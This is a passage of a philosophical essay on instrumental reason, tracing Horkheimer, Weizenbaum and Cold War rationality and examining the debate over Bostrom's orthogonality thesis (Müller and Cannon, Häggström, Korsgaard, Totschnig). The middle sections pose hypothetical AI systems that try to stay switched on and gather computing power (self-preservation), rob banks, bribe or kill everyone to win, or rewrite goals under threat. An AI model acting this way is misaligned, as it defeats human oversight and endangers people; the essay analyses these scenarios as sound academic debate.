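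Psychologists had offered other concepts. In 1905 Alfred Binet, who devised the first practical intelligence test with Théodore Simon, held that the fundamental faculty in intelligence is judgment, or good sense. He did not mean Plato's insight into the highest good. But good sense still concerns what a person chooses to do, since we would not say that a man who spent his life counting sand had good sense, however well he counted.

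### Cold War rationality

*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), by Paul Erickson, Judy Klein, Lorraine Daston and three colleagues, is the fullest history of this change. The book argues that American social scientists after 1945 tried to replace reason with what they called rationality, a set of formal rules that anyone, and ideally a machine, could apply mechanically to reach a definite best answer. Earlier thinkers also valued rules, but relied on judgment to decide when and how to follow them. The French philosopher Condorcet, for example, wanted to extend calculation to politics in the 1790s, but expected it to make people more humane as well as better informed.

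Erickson and his co-authors attribute the change to the fear of nuclear war and to the money and problems that the armed forces supplied. One case is the US Air Force's work on linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources. The Berlin airlift of 1948–49 was a natural application, since planners had limited aircraft, crews and runways for delivering food and coal. The method can find the schedule that delivers the most tonnes, but planners must first decide that tonnage is what matters, and the method can't help them do that.

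Like Horkheimer, Erickson and his co-authors describe a narrower concept displacing a wider one, encouraged by institutions with practical needs. They differ from him about the date and the cause: he described a centuries-long process involving Protestantism and the market, whereas they describe a few decades, mostly in the United States. They also think that Cold War rationality lost its unity by the 1980s, partly because psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had shown how often people break its rules. If they are right, the concept of reason has not changed in only one direction.

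They also describe something slightly different. Their main concern is rules that leave no room for judgment, while Horkheimer's is reasoning that does not question ends. A shrewd general who relies on experience rather than a formula may still never ask whether the war is worth fighting. Conversely, a clerk who mechanically applies the rule "Never turn away a refugee" is following a rule about what matters. The Cold War strategists combined mechanical rules with ends they took as given, and AI researchers inherited both, which makes it easy to overlook that either can exist without the other.

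### Weizenbaum's protest

Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known attack on instrumental reason from within computer science. He had fled Berlin with his family in January 1936 (Capurro, 2022, *Joseph Weizenbaum*). Between 1964 and 1966 he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions or asking them to say more. ELIZA understood nothing, but people confided in it, and some psychiatrists took it seriously as a form of treatment. This reaction and the use of computers in the Vietnam War led him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

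Weizenbaum said that he was fighting "the imperialism of instrumental reason", not reason itself. Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* (roughly, "Aged Badly"), confirms that Weizenbaum referred explicitly to Horkheimer. He quoted the passage of *Eclipse of Reason* where Horkheimer says that justice, equality and happiness have lost their intellectual roots. He also adapted Horkheimer's claim that function or effect was replacing meaning in language. Weizenbaum thought that computer systems had completed this process, reducing language to a mere instrument for influencing things and events.

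Weizenbaum traced the problem to the clock, which he considered the first autonomous machine, and did not adopt Horkheimer's economic history. The clock made people live by hours and minutes, and he thought they lost touch with direct experience as a result. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, pointed out that Weizenbaum described what happens when people treat every problem as a technical one but could not explain why they do so. Angus knew of only one attempt at an explanation, the Frankfurt School's idea that people who exchange everything for money get used to reducing different things to a common quantity. Angus did not commit himself to it.

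Angus also asked what Weizenbaum's alternative was. "Judgment" has to mean more than "whatever calculation leaves out", or the critic is defending something nobody can describe. Weizenbaum stressed the rich contexts in which people normally talk and think, but good judgment sometimes requires people to compare contexts or reject the one they grew up in. Horkheimer faces the same difficulty, since he described dialectical thinking without giving a method for it.

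Other critics were less friendly. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem, whom Sarasin quotes, replied that the dangers lay in the world's power structures, not in the technology. Sarasin thinks that Weizenbaum mistook the large machines of his day for computers in general and failed to foresee the personal computer. He also finds it contradictory to say that computers can only follow the logic we give them and yet threaten our autonomy. That charge seems too harsh, since an official can hide behind rules he wrote himself. But Weizenbaum's pessimism about conversation looks wrong today. According to Angus, he thought there could be no general solution to making computers understand natural language, but people now talk to machines about almost anything.

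Weizenbaum's main conclusion does not depend on that forecast. He held that the important question was what computers ought to do rather than what they can do. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he argued, people "ought not now give computers tasks that demand wisdom". John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", challenged him to show a way to knowledge besides science. Weizenbaum, quoted by Capurro, replied by asking whether any authentic model of man could avoid resting on philosophical and moral thinking. Horkheimer and the positivists had much the same argument thirty years earlier, and it was not resolved in either case.

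Bostrom's 2012 paper cites Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* once, for ELIZA, as an example of a very simple system to which people wrongly attribute a mind. The paper does not mention Weizenbaum's argument about instrumental reason, even though it defines intelligence as instrumental reasoning a page later. The argument deserved a mention, but it would not have refuted Bostrom. When Weizenbaum warned against giving machines tasks that need wisdom, he assumed that a machine could be powerful without being wise, and Bostrom's warning about superintelligence rests on a similar assumption.

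### What can a history of the concept prove?

Doubting the orthogonality thesis because of this history is a genealogical argument, which draws a conclusion about a concept from how it arose. A defender of Bostrom can reply that arithmetic has a history too. Mesopotamian scribes developed ways of writing numbers largely to record grain and livestock, often for temples and palaces that lived off other people's work. Seven sheep and five sheep still make twelve, whatever purpose the records served. In the same way, positivists and Air Force planners may have shaped the concept of intelligence as skill with means, but the thesis that such skill can go with almost any goal might still be true.

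The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks the history alone refutes the thesis. But we trust arithmetic because we can check it, for example by counting the sheep. Where we cannot check a belief directly, its origin can matter. Learning that someone kept a magnet next to your compass does not show that you are walking in the wrong direction, but it is a good reason to stop relying on the compass.

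Some of the support for the orthogonality thesis is of this less checkable kind. Bostrom writes that one can "easily conceive" of an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count grains of sand. We may find this easy because such a mind is possible, or because economists and programmers have taught us to picture a mind as a planner with a separate slot for its goal. Someone who learned about minds from Plato might find the sand-counter much harder to imagine, though Plato's teaching would also have shaped what they could imagine. The history therefore weakens the appeal to what we can easily imagine, but not arguments that don't depend on it, such as Bostrom's point that a plan can be good for achieving a bad aim.

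A history can also show that people chose one concept when they could have chosen another. Gross domestic product is a useful comparison because economists developed it in the same period. If a man marries his housekeeper and stops paying her, GDP falls, although she does the same work. The statement that GDP fell is true, and it misleads only readers who think GDP measures everything people do for one another. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the early American estimates, warned against using national income as a measure of welfare.

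A historian can point out that "intelligence" in Bostrom's sense omits what Binet called good sense and what Aristotle called practical wisdom. This is a reason to read the thesis carefully, not to reject it. Bostrom justified his choice by saying that we need to know about a system's skill with means to predict what it will do. Critics who prefer another concept therefore have to show that it would support better predictions, or that we should want more than prediction from a concept of intelligence.

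The comparison with arithmetic fails in one respect, because engineers build machines to fit their theory of intelligence, whereas the number of sheep does not depend on our theory of addition. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought of problem-solving as a search for means to a given goal, and they wrote a program that took its goal from the user. Such a program works for any goal the user enters because its designers built it that way, so we can learn little from this flexibility about minds that came about in some other way.

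## Must a general intelligence be able to judge its own ends?

The General Problem Solver could work out that a father needed a new car battery, but its only information about cars, batteries and fathers was what its users typed in. A machine that endangered humanity would need a far wider understanding of the world. Müller and Cannon (2021) argued in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a mind with that understanding could also question its own goal. If they are right, the intelligence that Bostrom warns about includes both skill at choosing means and the ability to judge ends, which Horkheimer thought modern people were losing.

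### One word in two senses

Müller and Cannon began with what they took to be the usual case for fearing AI:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They objected that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two premises, though they did not dispute either premise on its own. Someone could argue in the same way that herons stand on banks, banks lend money, and therefore herons stand on things that lend money.

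When Bostrom writes about losing control, he defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. When he states the orthogonality thesis, he means skill with means, which they call instrumental intelligence. Their own argument then runs as follows:

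1. A machine would escape human control only if it had general intelligence.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal only if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence.
3. If the usual case uses the word in both senses, its conclusion does not follow.
4. If the usual case uses the word in one sense throughout, one of its premises is false.
5. So the usual case fails either way.

Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence would not be enough to defend the orthogonality thesis. The thesis would then hold for the instrumental part of the machine's mind, but the machine would have the other parts too, so we couldn't conclude that the thesis holds for the machine as a whole.

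To support the claim about orthogonality, they point to human beings. Someone whose parents raised her to count grains of sand could start to wonder why she was doing it, and stop. If people can do this, they argue, a mind that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do it too.

### What general intelligence adds

Computers play chess and Go far better than any human, yet nobody expects a chess program to take over the world. Müller and Cannon explain this with the idea of a frame, which is roughly the set of things a problem-solver treats as relevant. A chess program's frame is the board. It excludes the electricity the program runs on and even what the pieces look like. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a machine with a wider frame, which seeks more computing power and tries to stay switched on so that it can play chess as well as possible. This machine is dangerous because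 it can reason about things outside the game. People do that too, for instance when they let a small child win because the point of playing is for both of them to enjoy it.

Müller and Cannon's main illustration compares a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its frame as the general does would stop short of noticing that its goal might not be worth pursuing. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. People who fear AI expect such a machine to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that its chances would improve if it killed everyone, but not that winning by superior play is more honourable or that some things are more important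 than winning at Go. This distinction seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

However, the general is a poor example for their purpose. She gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, so every change of frame serves an aim that she never questions. To show the ability they have in mind, she would have to ask whether her country ought to be fighting at all, and many able generals seem never to have asked this. Omohundro's machine likewise leaves the chessboard only to win the game. Both are formidable because they know about many things, but someone can consider a wide range of means to an end without judging the end itself. The adult who lets the child win comes closer, but even before the game started, he presumably wanted the child to be happy.

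"General" can refer to the range of subjects a mind has mastered or to an ability to judge ends. A machine needs range to be dangerous, but it may not need anything else. The ability to judge ends is close to what *Architectural Wisdom* calls wisdom, which it distinguishes from intelligence.

Critics made similar points to the two philosophers online, and the philosophers narrowed their claim in reply. They said they had looked for a sound version of the usual argument and had not found one, but were not trying to show that AI is safe. They conceded that they had read the argument as claiming that a superintelligence would definitely escape control, and that it perhaps did not need so strong a claim. They also restated it to say that there is an existential risk if there is a realistic prospect of a single system that is both out of human control and capable of having any goal. In this form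 the argument is plainly valid, and the dispute is about whether such a system could exist. The philosophers doubted that it could, because they thought a machine with little generality would be too limited to threaten everyone, while one with enough generality would be able to reflect on its goal.

One of their answers suggests that they misunderstand Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which concerns what an agent pursues and places no limit on what it can think about. They take the thesis to imply that a machine cannot even consider whether a world full of pleasure is better than a world full of pain.

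### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) accepted that a superintelligent machine could think about its goals and about ethics. Ethics is a domain that interests people, so a machine that surpassed us in virtually all such domains would be a better moral philosopher than any of us, but he denied that it would therefore behave well.

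Müller and Cannon listed four things that a defender of the orthogonality thesis might say: that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but would not, that they would never revise their goals after reflecting, or that they would revise them but not act on the new ones. Häggström rejected the first because a machine that could not reflect on its goals would not be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. He rejected the last because AI researchers use "goal" to mean whatever an agent acts to achieve, so a machine that carried on exactly as before would not have adopted a new goal.

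He left open how often a machine would reflect on its final goal. It would review its instrumental goals all the time, since choosing those well is a hallmark of intelligence. People seem more inclined than other animals to step back and consider their lives, so a machine cleverer than people might do so even more. But he thought this tendency could easily depend on how engineers had designed the machine.

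The remaining possibility was that a machine would reflect on its goal and keep it. Here he relied on the familiar point that an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it already has. A paperclip-maximiser considering whether to care about ecosystems instead would choose whichever option led to more paperclips, and in most situations that would mean keeping its goal.

Häggström allowed for exceptions and gave an example. A stronger machine captures the paperclip-maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its final goal. If the paperclip-maximiser obeys, the stronger machine will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. If it refuses, the stronger machine will destroy it and any paperclips they come across. Obeying would lead to more paperclips, so the paperclip-maximiser rewrites its goal. The order might fail against a machine that followed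 functional decision theory, a controversial approach intended partly to make agents immune to blackmail. If the order works, though, the machine has changed its final goal by reasoning about means, without considering whether ecosystems matter.

Häggström also thought that the list of thoughts supposedly closed to the Go-playing machine confused being able to consider a statement with being able to conclude that it is true. Any clever machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but a cleverer machine is less likely to conclude that it is. He argued that the same applies to "killing all humans has negative utility." To a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone would leave its number of wins unchanged, the statement is false, and the machine is intelligent enough to reject it.

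This is the weakest step in his reply. A machine that understood English would know that people do not mean "fewer wins at Go" when they call killing bad, just as an atheist knows what a priest means by "sin". He gives a better answer a little later, when he takes the statement to mean something definite, such as that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments. The machine can see that this is true, as an atheist can be an expert on canon law, and still kill everyone because it does not care about the Commandments.

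### Does thinking about a goal give an agent a reason to adopt it?

Thinking about a goal is not enough to make someone adopt it. A historian can spend years studying the crusaders and understand exactly why they wanted Jerusalem without wanting to conquer it. A confidence trickster has to know what his victims regard as decent, and he uses that knowledge to rob them. People who come to share an aim they previously only understood must have found something that counts in its favour.

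Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do find such things. But we can often explain this without supposing that they have discovered a truth about which ends are worth having. The woman whose parents raised her to count sand also gets cold on the beach, misses her friends and would like to see the mountains, and in time these desires may outweigh the one she learned as a child. People have many final goals, and reflection helps them find out which they care about more. A machine with a single final goal would have no other to weigh against it. So the human evidence shows that a general intelligence can change its goals, which Bostrom does not deny, but it does not show that every general intelligence would.

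An online critic had suggested that judging goals requires a further goal that stays fixed. The two philosophers granted that this raised a question, and said that answering it would require a theory of normative judgment, which they did not have. Without one, their argument does not explain how a paperclip-maximiser would go from considering another goal to preferring it.

The paper considers whether a defender could say that a machine might see that its goal was wrong and not be moved. It replies that this claim would need its own argument, and that anyone who accepted it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. The second point seems mistaken, because a brilliant machine that knows paperclips are worthless and goes on making them combines great intelligence with a bad final goal, which is what the thesis says is possible.

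They also thought that a defender might turn to relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other. They objected that people who warn of a risk to humanity could then mean only that it is a risk by their own standards, and could not even discuss the matter with someone who welcomed it. Häggström called this a straw man, since he is highly sceptical about objective moral truth and still argues about ethics almost daily.

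Häggström's argument has a gap, which emerged in an exchange with the biologist Patrik Lindenfors. Lindenfors asked why such an intelligent machine could not look beyond its narrow view, see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some deeper measure, and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up. He later admitted that this answer was a little circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal like making paperclips, which his opponents doubt.

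Most of the argument still holds if we make it conditional. If a machine compares goals only by the standard of its current goal, reflection will not change that goal, except through a bargain like the one about Kebnekaise. The argument sets no limit on how much such a machine might know. But it does not show that every mind compares goals this way, and humans do not seem to.

Häggström went further and proposed that all intelligence is instrumental, because he could think of hardly any aspect of it that doesn't serve some goal. This shows only that intelligence is useful, not that it consists solely of finding means to ends. Eyesight helps a hunter, but it isn't just an ability to hunt. Similarly, an ability to tell which ends are worth having, if people had one, would be useful even to a confidence trickster.

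He even regarded our changeable aims as a symptom of confusion, since people who do not know what they want try one goal after another. The paperclip-maximiser, by contrast, keeps to a single goal. He suggested that one of the closest human approximations to this dedication is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for his next shot of heroin.

### Korsgaard on why means matter

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, also discussed a heroin addict, but she described him as lacking self-control. In her account, he may understand well that he has good reason not to take the drug. His addiction makes it hard for him to act on that reason, so he takes the drug and tells himself that just this once it will do no harm.

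Her description of the addict is part of a larger argument about the rule "take the means to your ends". Most philosophers find this rule uncontroversial and disagree only about whether practical reason requires anything more. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) asked why the rule binds anyone.

Suppose a man has toothache, knows that only a dentist can cure it, and stays at home. He seems to be failing to do something he has reason to do. But if his end is whatever he most wants at the time, staying at home shows that he would rather avoid the drill. He has taken an excellent means to that end, and we have nothing to criticise. On this view, people can go wrong only by making mistakes about facts, like someone who mixes a martini with white vinegar because she thinks it is vodka. Nobody could knowingly break the rule that we should take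 the means to our ends, so the rule would only be a prediction of what people do. Korsgaard remarks that we might also be able to predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when someone criticises them, but we would not conclude that reason requires it.

To treat the rule about means as a requirement, we have to distinguish wanting an end from willing it. For Korsgaard, who follows Kant here, to will an end is to set yourself to bring it about, and so to use the means even when you feel like doing something else. The man with toothache has willed to get his tooth treated only if he stays committed to that end while he is dreading the drill. His desire cannot keep him committed, because at that moment he wants to avoid the drill. Something must make treatment an end that he ought to pursue. Korsgaard concludes that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless we are also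 required to have some ends. According to the abstract of *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, it is therefore incoherent to regard the rule about means as the only requirement of practical reason.

If this is right, Horkheimer conceded too much to subjective reason, because even the rule about means loses its authority once reason can no longer support any end.

Philosophers dispute the last step of her argument. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees that people have a power of choice beyond their desires, but he does not think that choosing an end commits anyone to regarding it as good. He points out that people can be clever in pursuing ends they reject. A woman may plan her revenge on a colleague superbly while knowing that it is petty and wrong. If she then forgot to post the anonymous letter, she would fail by a standard that does not depend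 on the merits of revenge. Wallace traces this standard to consistency among beliefs. Roughly, she cannot coherently intend to take revenge while believing that she will not do the one thing it requires.

Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, doubts there is any such requirement. On the view he takes from Hume, someone who wants a cure works out how to get one, and reason does not separately command them to get it.

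### Is a description enough?

Bostrom does not have to take sides in this dispute, because he avoided the word "rationality" and needs only to describe how powerful systems behave. A clock that loses five minutes a day is a bad clock, although no clock has a duty to keep time. Similarly, we can judge how well a machine plans by how accurately it counts sand, without supposing that it ought to count sand. The machine would still buy better cameras even if, as Korsgaard's argument implies, it would not be obeying a requirement of reason by doing so.

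She could reply that such a machine does not really reason. In her lecture she distinguished between putting two premises together to draw a conclusion and merely being caused by them to believe it, and compared this to the difference between jumping off a cliff and falling off one. But the machine would be just as dangerous to other people whether or not it really reasons.

A practical version of her point would be harder for Bostrom to dismiss. To finish anything that takes years, people have to stick to an end when they are bored or frightened, and perhaps they can do so only if they think the end is worth the trouble. If every possible planner needed this, skill at long-term planning would include some judgment about ends, and the description of intelligence would be incomplete. But people need this judgment because other desires tempt them away, and a machine that wanted only to count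 sand would have no competing desires to resist. People can also be wrong that an end is worth the trouble, as many with great willpower have been.

The philosopher David Enoch raised a related difficulty for Korsgaard's wider attempt to derive the standards of reason from what it is to be an agent. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), he asked why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but does not have to meet those standards. Humans may not have this option, since we can hardly stop being agents, but engineers might build shmagents without noticing.

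Her argument is more damaging to people who call the sand-counter perfectly rational because they think reason requires only taking the means to one's ends. That is a claim about what reason requires, so they have to explain where the requirement comes from. They could follow Wallace, but they cannot treat the rule as too obvious to need defending.

### Goals that depend on what one knows

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig argued that a general AI may very well modify its final goal as it develops its understanding of the world. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance, even if its goal is fixed from the start. Philosophers usually use "autonomy" for the stronger capacity to decide one's own goals. Most writers on the long-term risks of AI think that a machine could not rationally exercise this capacity, because changing its final goal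 would not serve that goal. Totschnig argued that this view relies on questionable assumptions about the nature of goals.

For example, physicians once believed that health depends on a balance between four fluids, or humours. Suppose that engineers who agree build a machine whose final goal is to keep the king's humours in balance. The machine studies the king and finds blood and bile, but no balance of the kind the theory describes. It cannot go on as before, because its goal makes sense only within a theory that it now knows to be false. It might look after the king's health or his temper, or stop altogether, but the old goal does not determine which. A more intelligent machine would reach this point sooner.

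The best answer to Totschnig is that reinterpreting a goal is different from judging it. Peter de Blanc had described the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) and explored ways for a machine to translate its old goal into the terms of its new theory. The king's machine might end up keeping his blood chemistry within certain limits. It would then have corrected a factual mistake, which is one of the two ways Hume allowed reason to correct a desire, but it would not have considered whether one man deserves so much attention. Many goals also survive any amount of learning. For example, a physicist who knows that a grain of sand is mostly empty space can still count the grains.

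Even so, Totschnig's argument adds an exception to those that Bostrom granted. A highly intelligent agent could not keep a final goal that makes sense only within a false theory, and such goals may be common. Saving souls, for example, is such a goal if there are no souls. Most of the orthogonality thesis is unaffected, because Totschnig's claim that a machine may change its goal is compatible with Bostrom's claim that a machine could have almost any goal.

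### Which form of the thesis survives?

Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea of picturing a machine's final goal as a ball that rolls across a landscape while the machine reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the ball can come to rest almost anywhere. If every sufficiently intelligent mind must arrive at the one true morality, it can rest in only one place. There could also be a few dozen resting places, in which case the machine's designers would have to find out which were good for people and start the ball near one of those.

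Totschnig's argument rules out some goals as ones an intelligence could settle on, and the human evidence shows that some people's goals change a great deal. Neither shows that these changes always lead towards kindness. When critics asked about this, the two philosophers said only that they assumed the results of reflection would not be random, but a machine could reflect in an orderly way and still reach a terrible conclusion.

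One form of the orthogonality thesis therefore survives these arguments. A mind could have any degree of skill at finding means and any amount of knowledge, including knowledge of what people believe about ethics, and still pursue more or less any final goal that makes sense given what it knows. Two stronger claims do not survive. The first is that intelligent minds in general keep their final goals when they reflect. Häggström's argument does not show this, because it applies only to minds that judge every goal by the one they already have. The second is that intelligence, in every sense of the word, is compatible with any goal. If "intelligence" includes judging ends well and acting on that judgment, an intelligent agent cannot have just any goal. Even the surviving form would be false if there were truths about ends that a mind with such wide knowledge was bound to learn and could not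 learn without being moved by them.

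## Are there reasonable ends to be known, and would knowing them move an intelligent agent?

Plato believed that some ends really are better than others, and that nobody can fully understand this without wanting to live accordingly. If he was right, and if a sufficiently intelligent mind must reach this understanding, the orthogonality thesis is false. Horkheimer regretted the loss of Plato's belief, but in the second chapter of *Eclipse of Reason* he criticised both the people who wanted to revive such beliefs and the positivists who were glad to lose them.

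### Why Horkheimer would not restore objective reason

Neo-Thomists wanted to revive the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who combined Christian doctrine with Aristotle's philosophy. They argued that modern people had become disoriented by giving up eternal truths about God and the good, and would recover by returning to them. Horkheimer agreed with much of this diagnosis. But he thought Enlightenment thinkers were able to undermine the old beliefs because those beliefs were poorly founded, and that deciding to believe them again would not make them better founded.

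Horkheimer also distrusted the motives behind the revival. He thought that people were recommending eternal truths as a remedy for social disorder. Anyone who adopts a belief in objective reason because it is useful has used subjective reason to choose it. A headteacher would reason in the same way if she brought back morning prayers because she had read that pupils at religious schools steal less. She might be right about the stealing, but she would be choosing prayer as a means to good behaviour, and would choose cameras instead if they worked better.

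This objection concerns motives, and a belief can be true even if people hold it for convenience. A neo-Thomist who had worked through Aquinas's arguments and found them sound could ignore it. Horkheimer was more interested in what the revival did for society than in refuting those arguments one by one. His claim about weak foundations therefore relies heavily on the old beliefs having lost support, which sometimes happens for bad reasons.

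Three recent articles, one by the American philosopher Sidney Hook, had urged people to trust scientific method. Horkheimer replied that positivists and neo-Thomists both rely on self-evident principles, but that neo-Thomists know they do, while positivists are "completely naive" about it. The positivists' main principle is that truth and science are the same thing, which no experiment could confirm. Hook could cite aeroplanes and vaccines as evidence that science has earned our trust, and they are good reasons to trust it on such matters, but they do not show that a question no scientist can settle, such as whether to bomb a city, has no better or worse answers.

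### Criticism from within

In the last chapter, Horkheimer called the classical systems of objective reason "untenable" because they glorify "an inexorable order of the universe", in a passage Shea quotes. In his 1931 inaugural lecture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had similarly objected that the German idealist Hegel covered up individual suffering by giving it a meaning within a rational whole. For example, someone who believes that a famine has its place in such a whole will find it harder to be angry with the people who exported the grain.

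Horkheimer proposed instead that people should use reason to examine reason. In his 1946 lecture, he said that reason must try to "recollect its origins" and understand its own self-destructive tendencies. A woman who always keeps her cupboards full of tins may learn that her grandmother began the habit after a famine. She can then ask whether she still needs the habit, a question that never occurred to her while it seemed the only way to keep a kitchen. Horkheimer hoped that people who recognised the urge to dominate nature in their own thinking could restrain it in a similar way.

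Horkheimer did not want philosophers simply to pick a side. He had observed that one philosophical school usually refutes another by rejecting all its work as false, whereas a dialectical philosopher tries to keep what is relatively true in each school (Horkheimer, 1939). By 1947 he could agree with positivists that nobody had demonstrated an eternal hierarchy of ends, and with Platonists that reason should do more than calculate.

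Shea finds two tasks for philosophers in the chapter. They should show that supposedly eternal principles, such as Aristotle's doctrine that some people are slaves by nature, are products of their time. They should also compare a society's professed ideals with the way people live in it. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, did this in 1852 when he asked an audience in Rochester, New York, what the Fourth of July meant to a slave. His listeners had just celebrated a declaration that all men are created equal, in a country with over three million slaves. Douglass did not have to prove the declaration true, because his listeners already professed to believe it.

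Critical theorists call this immanent critique, or criticism from within. It requires no knowledge of the order of the universe, but it works only if the society has decent ideals. A state that proclaims the rule of a master race and then enslaves its neighbours is living up to its ideals, and immanent critique gives no grounds for condemning it. Horkheimer had fled such a state and thought it could be criticised, so he needed another standard as well.

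The obvious candidate is relief from suffering. Horkheimer wrote in the 1930s that the human wish for happiness needs no justification, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he understood happiness as freedom from suffering. He offered no picture of the good life. In another essay from that period, which Shea quotes, he wrote that morality "does not admit of any grounding", whether by intuition or by argument. In *Eclipse of Reason*, according to Bartzel's *Faith in (Prophetic) Philosophy beyond the Boundaries of "Good" and "Bad" Religion*, Horkheimer wanted philosophers to translate the suffering of martyrs into language that others could understand, and he ended with a call for "faith in philosophy". Bartzel notes that he said little about how the translation should work. The details matter because martyrs have died on both sides of many religious wars, and we cannot judge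 from their suffering alone which side was right.

Horkheimer knew that recognising an evil does not remove it. In a conversation with Adorno, translated by Crane in *Rescue of the Enlightenment (October 1946)*, he said that consciousness of negativity, roughly of what is wrong or missing in the world, is not yet reconciliation. His alternative to objective reason is a way of finding fault, and he did not offer ends to replace the ones he criticised.

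### Lohmann's dilemma

In his 1993 essay "The Failure of Self-Realization", Georg Lohmann argued that Horkheimer must either rely on metaphysics or merely report a dislike of subjective reason. Lohmann thought that to call subjective reason defective, a critic needs a fuller concept of reason to compare it with.

Lohmann did concede to Horkheimer that people who treat everything as a means to self-preservation can end up giving away the self they wanted to preserve. Shea illustrates this with people who never seriously consider cycling around the world because it would be useful to no one, and who value their education only because it makes them employable. They survive, but they have abandoned most of what they might have wanted to survive for. In Lohmann's view, this proves only that such a life does not work, and does not justify an alternative.

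A believer in subjective reason could accept this criticism too. If the employable graduate wanted a happy life and has made herself miserable, she chose bad means, and she can see this without any wider concept of reason. Horkheimer needs the wider concept only when people have got what they wanted and he still thinks they were wrong to want it.

Shea answers that Lohmann recognises only one kind of criticism, in which a critic exposes falsehoods by appealing to an ultimate truth. Horkheimer had worked out another kind in the 1930s, and Shea develops his example of medicine. Doctors may revise their concept of cancer and might one day abandon it, but if two doctors disagree today about whether a patient has cancer, only one of them is right. Horkheimer also took from Hegel the idea that the specific way a concept fails helps us to form a better one. In Shea's example, Republicans misjudged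 the American electorate in 2012. The result gave them a reason to correct their picture of the voters, but not to conclude that nobody can know anything about voters. A critic of society can likewise use the best principles available and revise them when they fail. Such principles are neither eternal truths nor mere dislikes, so Lohmann's dilemma leaves out a possibility.

The medical comparison works better for facts than for ends. The two doctors who disagree about the tumour both want to cure the patient, but people who disagree about ends may share no such aim. Horkheimer's early answer was that they do, because everyone wants to avoid suffering. But the official who orders a prisoner's torture also wants to avoid at least his own suffering. To criticise him, Horkheimer has to claim that other people's suffering counts too, but he had said that claims of this kind have no proof.

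Shea thinks Horkheimer did not keep to the modest method in 1947. In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer blamed domination on what Shea calls identity thinking, the attempt to find concepts that fit things perfectly and leave nothing out. An example is a manager who thinks a personnel file contains everything worth knowing about an employee. Horkheimer wanted people to attend to what their concepts omit. He believed this avoided metaphysics, which he equated with the search for a perfect fit. Shea calls this a category mistake, because Horkheimer used the gap between concepts and things much as metaphysicians use ultimate truths, to condemn the separation of mind from nature as an illusion.

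This seems right about the text, but the fault can be repaired. Horkheimer could have treated the claim that concepts always leave something out as a generalisation that has survived many tests, as a pharmacist treats the claim that every drug has side effects. A bigger difficulty is that the principle does not rank ends. The personnel file leaves out the employee's kindness, but it also leaves out her spite, and a manager who notices both does not learn from this which to encourage.

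### Habermas and reason in conversation

Jürgen Habermas, once Adorno's assistant in Frankfurt, made a broader charge in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), accusing Horkheimer and Adorno of a "totalizing self-critique of reason" (quoted by the Institute for Social Ecology). If all reasoning is domination in disguise, then so is the reasoning that leads to this conclusion, and we have no more reason to trust it than any other.

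The Institute for Social Ecology's view that social domination debased reason suggests that people can use the undamaged part of reason to understand the damage. This is a good answer to the charge that Horkheimer and Adorno rejected reason, since they stated the opposite aim. It is harder to reconcile with Horkheimer's remark that reason was born from an urge to dominate, because a fault that reason had from the start does not look like damage done to it from outside. Shea points out that Habermas aimed his charge at *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and that *Eclipse of Reason* contains a developed solution, while the earlier book contains only hints of one.

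Habermas had already proposed a solution in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). He looked for reason in conversation, and thought Horkheimer and Adorno had been wrong to look for it in the relation between a single mind and the things it wants to know or control. If I say "You shouldn't have read her letters", I am claiming that a rule against reading other people's letters is right, and you are entitled to ask me why. If I threaten you instead of answering, I have stopped trying to reach an understanding and started trying to get my way. Habermas called the first kind of action communicative and the second strategic.

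Habermas held that a moral rule is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion from which nobody is excluded and in which only the better argument counts. By this test, we can rationally judge the dictatorship in Horkheimer's example. The industrialists who plan it could not win the free agreement of the people they intend to imprison, so their plan is unjustified even if it is certain to succeed. Habermas reaches this conclusion without claiming to know the order of the universe.

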